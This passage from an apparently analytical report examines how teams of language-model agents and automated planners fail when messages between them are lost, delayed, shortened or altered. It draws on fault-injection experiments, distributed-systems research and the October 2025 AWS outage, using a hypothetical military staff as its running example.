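Messages with missing content produced 69.6% of all silent failures. These figures exclude about a third of the failures in the main runs, which lacked complete records. The true overall rate could therefore differ from 20.7%, but incomplete records alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 76.2% and zero.

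When a message doesn't arrive, a timer runs out and the receiving program reports an error, regardless of the message's content. A shortened message doesn't trigger this error, so only a receiver that knows what the message should have contained can detect that part of it is missing. A conventional program might check for required fields, but a language model can produce a fluent answer from half a report.

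In one Reddit task, the Worker finished its search and sent its evidence to the Verifier. The interceptor removed three required items from the message, which the software could still read. The Verifier accepted the message when it should have rejected it, and no agent raised an alarm or asked for the missing items. The final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the evidence behind the answer.

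This scoring rule gives higher failure rates than counting only wrong answers would. A user who wanted only the answer would have been satisfied with that Reddit run. But the rule suits military targeting, because an officer who approves a strike can't tell whether the tanks are really at the northern bridge without seeing the intelligence agent's evidence.

The most damaging type of fault depended on the task. In the Flat workflow, missing content caused every software-repair run to fail, while altered content caused only 3.1% to fail. In the online shop, altered content caused 99.6% of runs to fail and missing content 53.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how each task used its evidence. Software repair required explicit evidence for the final decision, and a shortened message could omit it. In the shop, the Worker might already have completed the purchase or other action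 before a fault changed the evidence for it. A staff could not safely apply either ranking to its own messages, because a target report and an ammunition count differ at least as much as these tasks do.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in single agents that use software tools. It tested five combinations of model and agent design by altering the replies the agents received from their tools. The agents passed 184 of 200 tests in which the tool failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 in which the tool returned poor data.

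Zhou and colleagues also disturbed the network beneath the agents in 3,600 separate runs. In 36.0% of these runs, they recorded no effect on the messages that agents received. Corrupting packets, the small units in which a network carries data, never led an agent to accept altered content. Network software commonly detects damaged packets with a checksum, a number computed from the data, and can then resend them. A fixed network delay produced a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in the rest.

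If military networks behave like this test network, jamming should mostly cause late and missing messages, which agents tend to notice. Altered content would more often come from the software that queues, matches and reformats messages. Shortened messages could come from either source, because a connection can break during a transmission. A tactical radio that passes on damaged data without a checksum would be more dangerous than the network in the experiment.

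### When an agent can look again

Losing a message did less damage when an agent could still get the same information. This was clearest in the website-administration tasks, because the Worker used its tools repeatedly and often received fresh data after a fault. The table gives success rates for runs in which one message never arrived. Each run is paired with a fault-free run that succeeded, so every figure would be 100% without the fault.

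| Model | Workflow | Action request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sequential | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Hierarchical | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Flat | 75.0% | 78.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Sequential | 56.2% | 35.4% | 0% |
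| Qwen3.8-27B | Hierarchical | 55.1% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Flat | 55.1% | 34.7% | 100% |

Zhou and colleagues followed 110 DeepSeek runs in the Sequential and Hierarchical workflows after an observation went missing. The agents later received another table of data in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. In the other 28, they received no further table, and all 28 failed. When the evidence handoff was lost instead in the same tasks, the Worker had already finished using its tools. No run included another tool call, and every run failed.

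The Reddit, software-repair and office tasks included no step for observing again. When a request or an observation went missing, no agent went back for the information, and no run succeeded in any workflow. Whether an agent can recover therefore depends partly on the procedure its designers gave it. An intelligence agent that loses one drone picture can use the next while the drone is still overhead. If its finished estimate goes missing after the drone has left, the fires agent needs another copy or a way to ask for one.

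### What a second path adds

Under faults, teams in the Flat workflow completed 53.0% of their runs, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. Despite its name, Flat keeps the whole Sequential chain and adds only a direct branch that carries the Worker's evidence to the Decision agent. This branch splits off before the point where the interceptor damaged the evidence handoff, so the Decision agent could still receive an intact copy. Flat's higher completion rate is therefore not evidence that teams do better without a chain of command.

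The choice of faults also favoured Flat. Five of the six faults in the main runs affected the evidence handoff, the only step the extra branch protects. When the handoff never arrived, Flat's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than Sequential's. Flat succeeded in 584 runs that failed under Sequential, and no run that succeeded under Sequential failed under Flat. When an action request or an observation went missing, the workflows differed by less than one percentage point, because the Worker had nothing sound to send by either path. Flat's overall lead would have been much smaller if more of the faults had occurred early in the chain.

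The result supports giving important evidence a second route, but gives no reason to think hierarchies are worse. The Hierarchical workflow did as badly as Sequential because its evidence also had only one route. A hierarchy with a second route from the Worker to the Supervisor might have done as well as Flat, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* compared three structures on four types of task. The researchers made some agents introduce mistakes but left the links between agents working. The hierarchy lost the least performance, 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two structures. In the hierarchy, one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, so each of the two could correct the other. This arrangement may help when an agent sends a bad estimate but not when the estimate never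 arrives.

The extra branch also did little to reduce silent failures, in which a bad message passes unnoticed and spoils the task. Among runs with complete records, it cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% in Sequential to 32.1% in Flat, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. Silent failures therefore made up over half of the failures in Flat. A staff that duplicated its links and then counted only alarms would see a large improvement, even though silent failures would be almost as common as before.

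### Faults in tools and the choice of model

Adding a second path for evidence helped much more than replacing the language model. Across 1,408 faults that Zhou and colleagues tested with every combination of model and workflow, changing the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failed runs, while changing to the Flat workflow, which adds a second path, rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. A different model helped little when the evidence never reached it. The choice of model mattered more once the second path made the evidence available, so clean-conditional loss under Flat ranged from 36.8% to 61.6% across models.

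The larger Qwen model did not handle faults better than the smaller one. When an observation went missing during a website-administration task, the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in about 35% of runs and the 9-billion-parameter model in more than 75%. The two models belong to different generations, and each had its own set of successful fault-free runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) makes a similar claim in its subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". That study modelled its faults on incidents from 1,774 repositories of software that connects agents to tools.

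A better model may still detect bad data more often. *AgentCheck* ran 40 tests with poor data on each agent. The Llama agent passed 13, the GPT-4.1 mini agent 15, two Gemini agents 19 each and the DeepSeek agent 29. Since missing content causes most silent failures, a model that reliably requested the rest of an incomplete report would prevent a large share of them. Zhou and colleagues' three models are too narrow a sample to rule out that a better model could do this.

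Other fault-injection studies have broken different parts of the system, so their results do not combine easily with these. According to Zhou and colleagues, AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alters the replies that agents get from the language model. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes message faults in a wider catalogue of faults in multi-agent teams. The faults in both studies could make an agent send a poor message over a working link, which would need a different repair from a link that damages good messages.

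Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested single agents on tasks such as booking travel and answering customers, and interfered with their tools. Agents that simply alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), while agents that also reviewed their own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta thinks the first group's simpler retry procedure probably helped, but with so few faults, chance could explain the difference.

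The agents in *ReliabilityBench*, with a recovery rate of about four in five, had an easier problem than those in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where the failure rate was about four in five. When a retry could fix the fault, the *ReliabilityBench* test software sent the agent an error message, so the agent knew something had gone wrong and could call the same tool again. An agent on the receiving end of a broken handoff may get no error message and have no way to call the sender.

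### Resending, checking and asking again

Zhou and colleagues tested two types of protection in a separate study of 1,098 runs. The first resends a message that did not arrive and discards duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and obtains it again if not. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, 72 (67.9%) succeeded only with the first type and the other 34 (32.1%) only with the second.

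Resending messages and checking evidence protected against different faults. Resending raised success from zero to 100% when a message went missing or arrived twice, but did little when evidence was damaged, because the sender had no sign that anything was wrong. Evidence checking raised success from 55.6% to 100% when part of the content was missing, and from 50.0% to 100% when the evidence carried the wrong identity. With both protections, every run succeeded under all five faults in the study.

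That perfect score depends on the resent message getting through. Repeating a radio message will probably work if the interference is a brief burst of static, but not if a jammer stays on. Asking for another copy of damaged evidence also fails if the copy has the same damage. In that case, the checking agent has to prompt a new check of the original source, such as the website in the experiment or a sensor on the battlefield.

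Zhou and colleagues tested the limit of recovery by extending the fault to the recovery messages and then to the spare path as well. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded at each stage with both protections in place.

| What the fault hit | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| The first evidence handoff | 18 | 18 |
| The first handoff and the recovery messages | 0 | 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0 | 0 |

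These results fall as abruptly as the invented curve for a brittle network at the start of this report. Flat loses no performance as the fault spreads until the last path fails, and then it loses all of it. Protection delays Sequential's collapse by one stage, but the drop is still abrupt. The results cover only three stages and one type of task, so they are far from a full curve for a staff. Success was also scored as all or nothing, and a measure that gave credit for a partly useful plan might have shown a more gradual decline.

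Success in the final task can also hide errors earlier in the chain. In another part of the protection study, unprotected Flat teams completed every faulty run, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The teams still succeeded because of the direct branch. Their results gave no sign that the check was not working, so the agents would have had no warning if the direct branch had later failed too. With evidence checking, agents no longer accepted the incorrect evidence.

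Checking need not add much traffic. Agents that fetched the evidence again only after a failed check made two fewer network requests in each clean run than agents that always fetched it twice, a reduction of 15.4% in Sequential and 13.3% in Flat. That reduction would matter on a crowded radio channel, although a failed check still adds traffic when the link is already working badly.

### Lost replies and late messages

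Resending is riskier when the message is an order to act. Suppose a logistics agent orders a convoy to take shells to the guns and gets no confirmation. Either the order or the confirmation may have been lost. Two convoys may leave if the agent repeats an order that had arrived, and the guns may run out of shells if it doesn't repeat one that was lost.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this problem with software that carried out actions proposed by language models. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, using 96 recorded model responses. The full version of the software recorded each action in a ledger before sending it and gave the action a permanent identifier so that the receiving system could reject duplicates. After a failure, it queried the receiving system to find out what had happened. Three simpler versions lacked these safeguards.

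Each simpler version repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials after a crash or a repeated request, and in 66 of 100 trials when the reply was lost or late. The full version repeated none in these trials. Xu then switched off only the step that queries the receiving system about what happened. The software still made no duplicates, but in all 100 trials on Linux it could not determine whether the action had taken place. Similarly, refusing duplicates would stop the second convoy from leaving, but the logistics agent could not confirm whether the first had left until it had a working link.

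Whether an action was repeated also depended on the form of the order. When replies were lost, the simpler versions repeated every action that added an alert or updated a ticket, but never one that changed a case only if it was still in its earlier state, because the first request had already changed that state. An order to release a particular convoy only if it is still at the depot would have the same protection.

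With its safeguards, the full version completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. When Xu made the full version's evidence records fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved rather than finish them without a record. Xu's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. All the software in each trial ran on one machine. The trials all came from 24 constructed cases, so the large trial counts give less independent evidence than they seem to.

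Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that can drop, delay or shorten messages between agents. They used it to delay one message by one second. This added an average of about 1.3 seconds to the running time of a simple team of two agents. In ChatDev, a larger team that designs, writes and tests software, it added an average of 59.2 seconds, with a median of 6.6.

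An average so far above the median means that a few very long runs account for much of the effect. Language-model agents also take a different number of steps each time they repeat a task. If two runs of ChatDev differ by a minute for this reason, dividing by the one-second delay turns the difference into a sixtyfold amplification. The experiment suggests that delays can grow in a team with many exchanges, but 59.2 is an unreliable estimate of how much. Repeating the experiment many times with a longer delay would separate the effect of the delay from ordinary variation.

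### How often messages fail in ordinary use

Fault injection measures what happens after a message fails, not how often messages fail. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) studied problems that developers and users had reported in 21 open-source projects. They began with 22,848 closed reports and kept 944 that concerned teams of agents. Only 2.6% of these were communication issues, and six reports concerned a failed connection. Of the 540 causes they could identify, 6.9% were communication problems.

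A broader definition that adds 62 reports of poor coordination and handoff to the communication issues raises the share to about 9%. Rehman and colleagues put those 62 under orchestration, their largest category, which holds 22.0% of all reports. Their memory category includes 42 reports of lost context and 36 of agents that saw different versions of the same data, and some of these would also count as link failures in a military staff. In one of the handoff problems, the network was working, but the software wrongly classified the events that the next agent needed and filtered them out.

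Teams of agents also fail often when every message arrives. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates between agents without injecting any faults. Of 7,300 attempts at a task, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They examined 3,211 failed debates of more than one round, and in 94.9% of them the agents had failed to recover from an error or accept a correction. Giving agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while arranging them in a hierarchy made no significant difference.

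Neither study can show how often links would fail in a command system. Open-source developers do not work under jamming, and a user whose connection drops for a minute may try again without filing a report. Reports also miss failures that nobody notices, such as when a Verifier accepts a shortened message and the final answer looks reasonable.

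## How do automated planners fail when they stop hearing from one another?

An automated planner is a program that decides what to do, when to do it and with which resources, then revises the plan as reports come in. Most functional agents in a staff would be such planners. The fault-injection experiments followed one task at a time and recorded whether it succeeded. Planners in a headquarters would run for days, and each would keep its own record of commitments to and from the others. If a message is lost, two of these records can still differ long after the link has recovered. Most of the evidence on such failures comes from programs older and simpler than language-model agents, including simulated helicopter pilots from the 1990s and the software that runs cloud data centres.

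### Five failures between two planners

Suppose at 03:00 the fires agent asks the logistics agent whether the guns have 200 shells. The logistics agent confirms that they do and marks the request as answered, but the reply never arrives. The fires agent holds its plan until it hears back, and the logistics agent doesn't resend the reply because it has marked the request as answered. Both agents have followed their rules, but the fires agent is still waiting when the tanks cross the bridge at 04:00. A time limit would end the wait, but its length is hard to choose. If replies usually take two minutes but sometimes take six on a busy channel, a three-minute limit will treat some slow replies as lost, while a ten-minute limit will use up a sixth of the available hour.

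An agent that misses an update can act on a stale plan that conflicts with other agents' plans. For example, at 02:00 the intelligence agent forecasts a crossing at the northern bridge, and at 02:40 it changes the forecast to the southern one. The logistics agent receives the change but the fires agent doesn't. The logistics agent sends the night's shells to the southern guns, while the fires agent assigns the strike to the northern guns. Each plan is consistent with the forecast its agent holds, so neither agent can find the error by checking its own work. Numbering the forecasts would reveal the mismatch only when the two agents next exchanged a message and compared numbers.

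Planners can also promise one resource twice. Suppose two headquarters share twelve trucks, and each has a logistics agent that normally tells the other agent before taking any. If the link between them fails, one agent might promise eight trucks to an artillery unit while the other promises seven to a field hospital. Each agent's records show twelve free trucks, but together they have promised fifteen. Nobody notices until some drivers receive two sets of orders. The agents could prevent this by agreeing beforehand to use no more than six trucks each, but then the artillery unit could not have eight even if the hospital needed only three.

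Resending a message can make an agent do a task twice, as with the convoy order whose confirmation went missing. Xu, whose tests showed that permanent identifiers can prevent such repeats, also ran the software without the ledger in which it recorded its actions. No action happened twice in 300 trials, probably because the receiving system still refused duplicates. But in all 170 trials that checked for unrecorded actions, an action had taken effect and the software had no record of finishing it. This is close to true by definition, since Xu had removed the ledger that would have held the record. A logistics agent that restarts after a crash and has kept no log is in the same position, because it has no record that the trucks have left.

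Two planners may replan endlessly in response to each other even if every message arrives, when the messages arrive late. Suppose messages take five minutes. At 06:00 the logistics agent sends a convoy down the east road, and the agent that moves the guns picks the same road. At 06:05 each learns of the clash and switches to the west road. At 06:10 each learns that the other has switched too, and both go back. If messages were instant, the first agent to switch would end the clash, because the other would learn that the east road was free. A rule giving the guns priority would also prevent the loop, provided both agents had it before the delays began. Two copies of one language model may be especially prone to this failure, because they tend to make the same choice when given the same information.

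### Tambe's helicopters

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes some of these failures in a military training simulator, where each program flew one attack helicopter in a company of up to eight. The programs cooperated by following fixed plans. The company would stop at a holding point while one or two scouts flew ahead to look at the battle position, then reported back so that the others could move up. The plans worked with two or three programs and a few enemy vehicles, but broke down repeatedly in larger exercises in 1995 and 1996.

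Tambe lists nine of the breakdowns, four of which ended with helicopters waiting indefinitely. In one, a scout flew into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited at the holding point for its report. In another, the scout was the only helicopter to reach the holding point. It scouted the battle position anyway, then waited for a company that no longer existed. A third company was accidentally sharing its radio channels with another company, and it stalled when interference destroyed its commander's first message.

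Only two of the nine breakdowns began with a lost message. Others began with a crash, incomplete orders or a pilot that never told its teammates what it knew. In one of these other cases, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone. Tambe calls the list a small sample, so the proportions mean little. But it shows why a broken link is hard to diagnose from the receiving end, since the pilots at the holding point can't tell a crashed scout from a jammed radio.

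Tambe's team first added a special rule for each breakdown, but new ones kept appearing as the missions became more complex. Tambe then wrote STEAM, a set of 283 general rules about teamwork. It draws on Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions, in which a team mutually believes something if everyone believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. A team is jointly committed to a goal if its members mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it, that they all want to achieve it, and that each will stay committed until they mutually believe it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A pilot who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible therefore has to try to make sure that the others know too, rather than just leave. Under this rule, the commander who flew home alone would have told the company that the engagement was over.

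In STEAM, the leader begins a joint step by announcing it, and repeats the announcement if the team has not committed to the step within a time limit. The other pilots then announce their commitment in turn. No one starts until all of them have replied, so one missing reply holds up the whole team. With eight helicopters, starting a joint step takes at least eight broadcasts.

The rules also specify which roles each step needs. Scouting needs both a scout and a company waiting to use the report, so losing either makes the step impossible. If a role is vacant, the pilots look for a substitute whose current job is not essential. When the orders mistakenly left out a scout, another group of helicopters could take over the scouting. When the scout had crashed, Tambe found that no repair was possible, but the company at least recognised the failure and went home.

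The pilots had to know about a crash to react to it, and in the helicopter simulator they could infer it when a teammate's aircraft was destroyed. Tambe also used STEAM for a simulated soccer team, whose players often failed to recognise that a teammate had not done its part, for example in completing a pass. This was one reason the soccer team could reuse only 38% of the STEAM rules. A military staff would be more like the soccer team, because a fires agent can't see a logistics agent in another headquarters. It would need a regular signal that the other agent was still working, and that signal would have to cross the same link as their other messages.

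Announcing every development would overload the radio, so Tambe's pilots weighed each message before sending it. A pilot sent a message only if

τ × M > C,

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know the information, M is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and C is the cost of sending. In clear weather, the pilots didn't announce each point they passed on their route, because the others could see it too and little depended on it. They did announce enemy tanks, because missing them could be disastrous even if most of the team had probably seen them.

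Tambe compared this selective team with a cautious team that always sent its messages and a reckless team that sent very few. In six versions of a mission with four pilots, the selective and cautious teams always succeeded, but the cautious team used 10 to 20 times as many messages. In the normal version, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a transport mission, a reckless team succeeded with one or two messages when everything ran on time, but performed badly when the transports arrived late. A staff that measured its need for links on quiet days would underestimate that need.

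None of the six versions made messages disappear, and the formula assumes that every message sent arrives. If only a fraction r of messages arrive, the same reasoning gives r × τ × M > C. On a link that delivers half its messages, a warning must be worth twice as much before an agent will send it. The agent would send fewer messages as the link got worse, unless it also raised τ to allow for its teammates knowing less. Tambe's rule for repeating an announcement fixes the breakdown in which radio interference destroyed the commander's message. But he acknowledges that mutual belief is notoriously difficult to reach over an unreliable channel, and leaves the general problem to future work.

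### Agreeing on times in advance

Planners can avoid some of the waiting by settling their timing while the link still works. Suppose the intelligence agent will finish its estimate by minute 30, and the fires agent must start at least 10 minutes after the estimate is ready, so that an officer has time to review it. To start as early as possible, the fires agent has to know when the estimate was finished. If the two agents instead agree that fires will start no earlier than minute 40, the gap will always be at least 10 minutes and neither has to send a message about timing, although the estimate itself must still reach the fires agent.

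The agreement wastes time when the intelligence agent finishes early. If the estimate is ready at minute 12, fires could start at minute 22, but under the agreement they start at minute 40, 18 minutes later. If the estimate is equally likely to be ready at any time between minutes 10 and 30, the average delay is 10 minutes. The agents could agree on an earlier handover, but that would leave less time for the intelligence work. The table shows when fires start in each case.

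| Estimate ready | With a message about timing | Agreed: finish by 30, start from 40 | Agreed: finish by 20, start from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 12 | 22 | 40 | 30 |
| Minute 18 | 28 | 40 | 30 |
| Minute 25 | 35 | 40 | 30, five minutes too soon |

In the bottom right case, the intelligence agent has broken the agreement. Only a message can stop the fires agent from starting before the officer finishes the review.

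Luke Hunsberger introduced this method, called temporal decoupling, in 2002. *Distributing the Control of a Temporal Network among Multiple Agents* (Hunsberger, 2003) explains it with two events that must happen in order between times 0 and 10. One agent agrees to carry out the first event by time 4, and the other agrees to carry out the second at time 4 or later. The events will then happen in the right order whatever times the agents choose within those limits. Hunsberger proved that any set of such timing rules that has a solution can be split in this way, however the events are divided among the agents.

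The resulting schedules can be tight, as Hunsberger acknowledges, because every agent gives up some freedom to work independently of the rest. His 2003 paper offers a looser version, in which one agent stays dependent on the others and fits its timing around theirs, leaving more slack in the plan as a whole. A staff could give the dependent position to the agent with the most reliable link, although that agent would be the worst affected if its link failed.

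Decoupling also lets agents absorb small delays without communicating, unless a delay breaks an agreement between them. Boerkoel and Durfee (2013), in *Distributed Reasoning for Multiagent Simple Temporal Problems*, give the example of Chris, a doctor who promises to leave an exercise plan for her patient Ann by 10:00, while Ann agrees not to start the exercises before then. If Chris's bus is a minute late, she can adjust her own morning without telling Ann. If it is more than half an hour late, she will miss the deadline and the two must agree on a new one, perhaps 10:15.

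In a battle, large delays and broken links may well occur together. A missile strike that forces the intelligence agent onto a slower backup server could also cut its cable to the fires agent. The estimate would then miss its deadline when the agents had no way to set a new one. Decoupling also covers only timing, so the fires agent could start on time at minute 40 but with yesterday's estimate. Giving each logistics agent six trucks applies the same principle to resources and similarly reduces flexibility.

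### When two planners can reach a third but not each other

In a partial network partition, two agents can't reach each other, but both can still reach a third. Suppose a fires agent and a logistics agent lose contact with each other, but both can still reach the planning agent that starts and stops them. When the fires agent stops hearing from the logistics agent, it concludes that the logistics agent has crashed and asks the planning agent for a replacement. If the planning agent agrees, two logistics agents will give orders to the same trucks. If it refuses because its own link to the logistics agent works, the fires agent still won't have an ammunition count.

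The planning agent could pass messages between the fires agent and the logistics agent if its designers had given it that job. It would then carry the broken link's traffic as well as its own. The designers would also need to have the fires agent try this route before declaring the logistics agent dead.

Cloud software often has to deal with partitions. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 failures that resulted from partitions in 25 widely used systems. The paper reports that most had catastrophic effects, such as lost data, crashes, the return of deleted data and broken locks. A lock reserves something for one user at a time, so a broken lock can let two users claim the same thing, as the two logistics agents claimed the same trucks.

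Cutting off a single machine was enough to cause 83% of the failures, or about 113 of the 136, according to the research team's slides. 64% of the failures needed either no user activity or activity on only one side of the partition, so letting users reach only one side, as some designers had done to keep their systems safe, would not have prevented them. Alquraan and colleagues were surprised by how many of the failures came from partial partitions.

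The researchers started with partitions that had led to failures, so their 83% describes how small a break can be and still cause a failure, not the chance that isolating a machine will cause one. Even a staff of seven agents could be affected, since three machines were enough to reproduce 83% of the failures. Testing could reproduce 93%. An armed force could therefore look for many such faults in a small laboratory before connecting the agents to a real headquarters.

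Two later studies examined partial partitions. *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning* (Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues) studied the failures they caused in 12 popular systems and found that a system could fail when one machine lost only some of its connections. An extended version covering 13 systems, *Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022), traced the failures mainly to design flaws. The weak points included scheduling and membership management, which keeps track of the machines in the group. A staff of agents would need both functions, and the fires agent's request for a second logistics agent is a membership error.

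### Why trouble can outlast the break

Planners don't always recover when the link between them is restored. Suppose a server that answers questions about ammunition can handle 100 requests a minute and normally receives 80. While the link is down, the agents' radios store the requests, then deliver them all at once when it returns. An agent that gets no answer within five minutes of delivery sends its request again.

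After a six-minute break, 480 stored requests reach the server. It works through them in 4.8 minutes, so every agent gets its answer before the five minutes are up. New requests keep arriving at 80 a minute, which leaves the server 20 a minute of spare capacity, and the queue clears after 24 minutes.

A seven-minute break leaves 560 stored requests, which take 5.6 minutes to answer. Requests at the back of the queue wait more than five minutes, so the agents that sent them time out and send them again. The copies lengthen the queue, later requests also time out, and soon the agents are sending nearly everything at least twice. The server then receives 160 or more requests a minute but can handle only 100, and it spends much of its time on copies of requests it has already answered. The queue keeps growing until someone intervenes, even though the link works again and the agents need no more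 information than before. A six-minute break would have caused a delay of less than half an hour.

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) called this a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that then sustains itself. Their examples came from years of running large systems. Engineers had fixed particular cases after they happened, but Bronson and colleagues knew of no systematic way to build systems that would resist metastable failures nobody had yet seen.

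Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated how new the problem was, since specialists in control systems, health care and operations research have long known about similar ones. If anything, that makes the mechanism more credible, because it isn't peculiar to cloud software. The examples in the 2021 paper were simplified versions of failures at Facebook, so Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports from other organisations, large and small, to find out how common such failures were (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*). Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) try to predict them in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combining queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to work out when a service becomes vulnerable.

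Resending helped the language-model teams when one message went missing, but it becomes dangerous when many agents resend at once to a server near its limit. In the example, the agents would have avoided the collapse by waiting longer before each new attempt, or the server could have discarded the duplicate messages. Either change has to be in place before the connection breaks. Once the queue is growing, an operator has to reduce the incoming work or empty the queue, and in a headquarters that would mean deciding which agents' questions to discard.

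### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, several of these failures occurred in sequence during an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*, the outage lasted about 15 hours and crashed or slowed thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat. The automated components at fault were conventional programs that followed fixed rules, not language-model agents. The outage began with a delay inside Amazon's own software, not with jamming or a cut cable.

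AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs that manage the address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Those services find the database by looking up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The first program, the DNS Planner, regularly draws up new plans that list the machines to which the address should lead. Three copies of the second, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the system can survive the loss of one.

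Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, one Enactor made this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the latest. The second Enactor then began deleting plans much older than its own. At about the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and, because its check was out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this emptied the address record. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

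| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 23:48 | The address record becomes empty and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 20 October, 00:38 | Engineers identify the DNS fault |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the server-management system |
| 05:28 | The server-management system has renewed its leases on all servers |
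| 10:36 | Delays in sending out network settings return to normal |
| 13:50 | New virtual servers start normally again |
| 14:20 | The outage ends, by Amazon's account |

A staff of language-model agents could fail in the same way as the two Enactors. A fires agent might check that it has the latest estimate, spend eight minutes drafting a strike plan, and send it when a newer estimate is already in use elsewhere. Language models can take a long and unpredictable time over a task, which makes the check more likely to be out of date by the time the plan is sent. The agent could check again immediately before sending, or the receiver could refuse any plan based on an older estimate than its own. A capable language model might have hesitated before deleting the only address of a busy database, but language-model agents have often accepted messages with important parts missing, so a designer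 could not count on such caution.

Amazon's DynamoDB database was unreachable for about two hours and 37 minutes, and the system that manages the company's physical servers then took longer than that to recover. This system holds a lease on each server and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers that were already running carried on normally, but Amazon could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

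When DynamoDB came back at 02:25, the management system tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies before limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the system, which emptied the queues. The last leases were back at 05:28, about three hours after the database recovered.

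Seven agents reconnecting to one server would probably not cause congestion on this scale. A large shared command system such as Maven Smart System might, because all its users and agents would try to reconnect after an outage. An enemy who understood this could jam a link just long enough to build up a queue, then let the staff's retries prolong the damage.

The recovery created a further backlog at Amazon. New virtual servers were starting again, but the programs that check the health of load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, brought some of them into use before their delayed network settings had arrived. Checks therefore alternated between failing and passing, even when the equipment was healthy. The system took equipment out of service after each failure and put it back after each success. This extra work slowed the health checks, which led other automatic rules to remove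 still more capacity. As with the convoy and the guns on the east and west roads, programs kept reacting to late information and changing the situation for one another. At 09:36, engineers stopped the cycle by turning off the automatic removal.

Amazon's support website failed for a different reason. It had switched to another region as planned, and its designers had arranged for it to bypass a system that supplied account details if that system did not respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid answers, which the designers had not prepared for, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

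This rests largely on Amazon's own account, which The Pragmatic Engineer criticises for not explaining why the recovery took so long. Amazon's planned changes partly explain the delay. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition between them, and promised to limit incoming work according to queue length. It is also adding tests of how the server-management system recovers, alongside its existing tests of how the system handles scale. An armed force that wanted to find this kind of fault would have to keep its exercises running for some hours after restoring the links.

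## What can agents that are cut off still be guaranteed to agree on?

Amazon's engineers could fix the race between their two Enactors by changing the programs. But computer scientists have proved that separated agents can fail in some ways that no program can avoid. Each proof depends on assumptions, though, and a designer who can change one can sometimes make agreement possible again.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

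Jim Gray, a database researcher, described the best-known of these problems in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and their only link is a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, follow the exchange on a night when every message gets through. General A proposes an attack at dawn. A can't tell whether the proposal arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A then has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, but can't tell whether this new message arrived.

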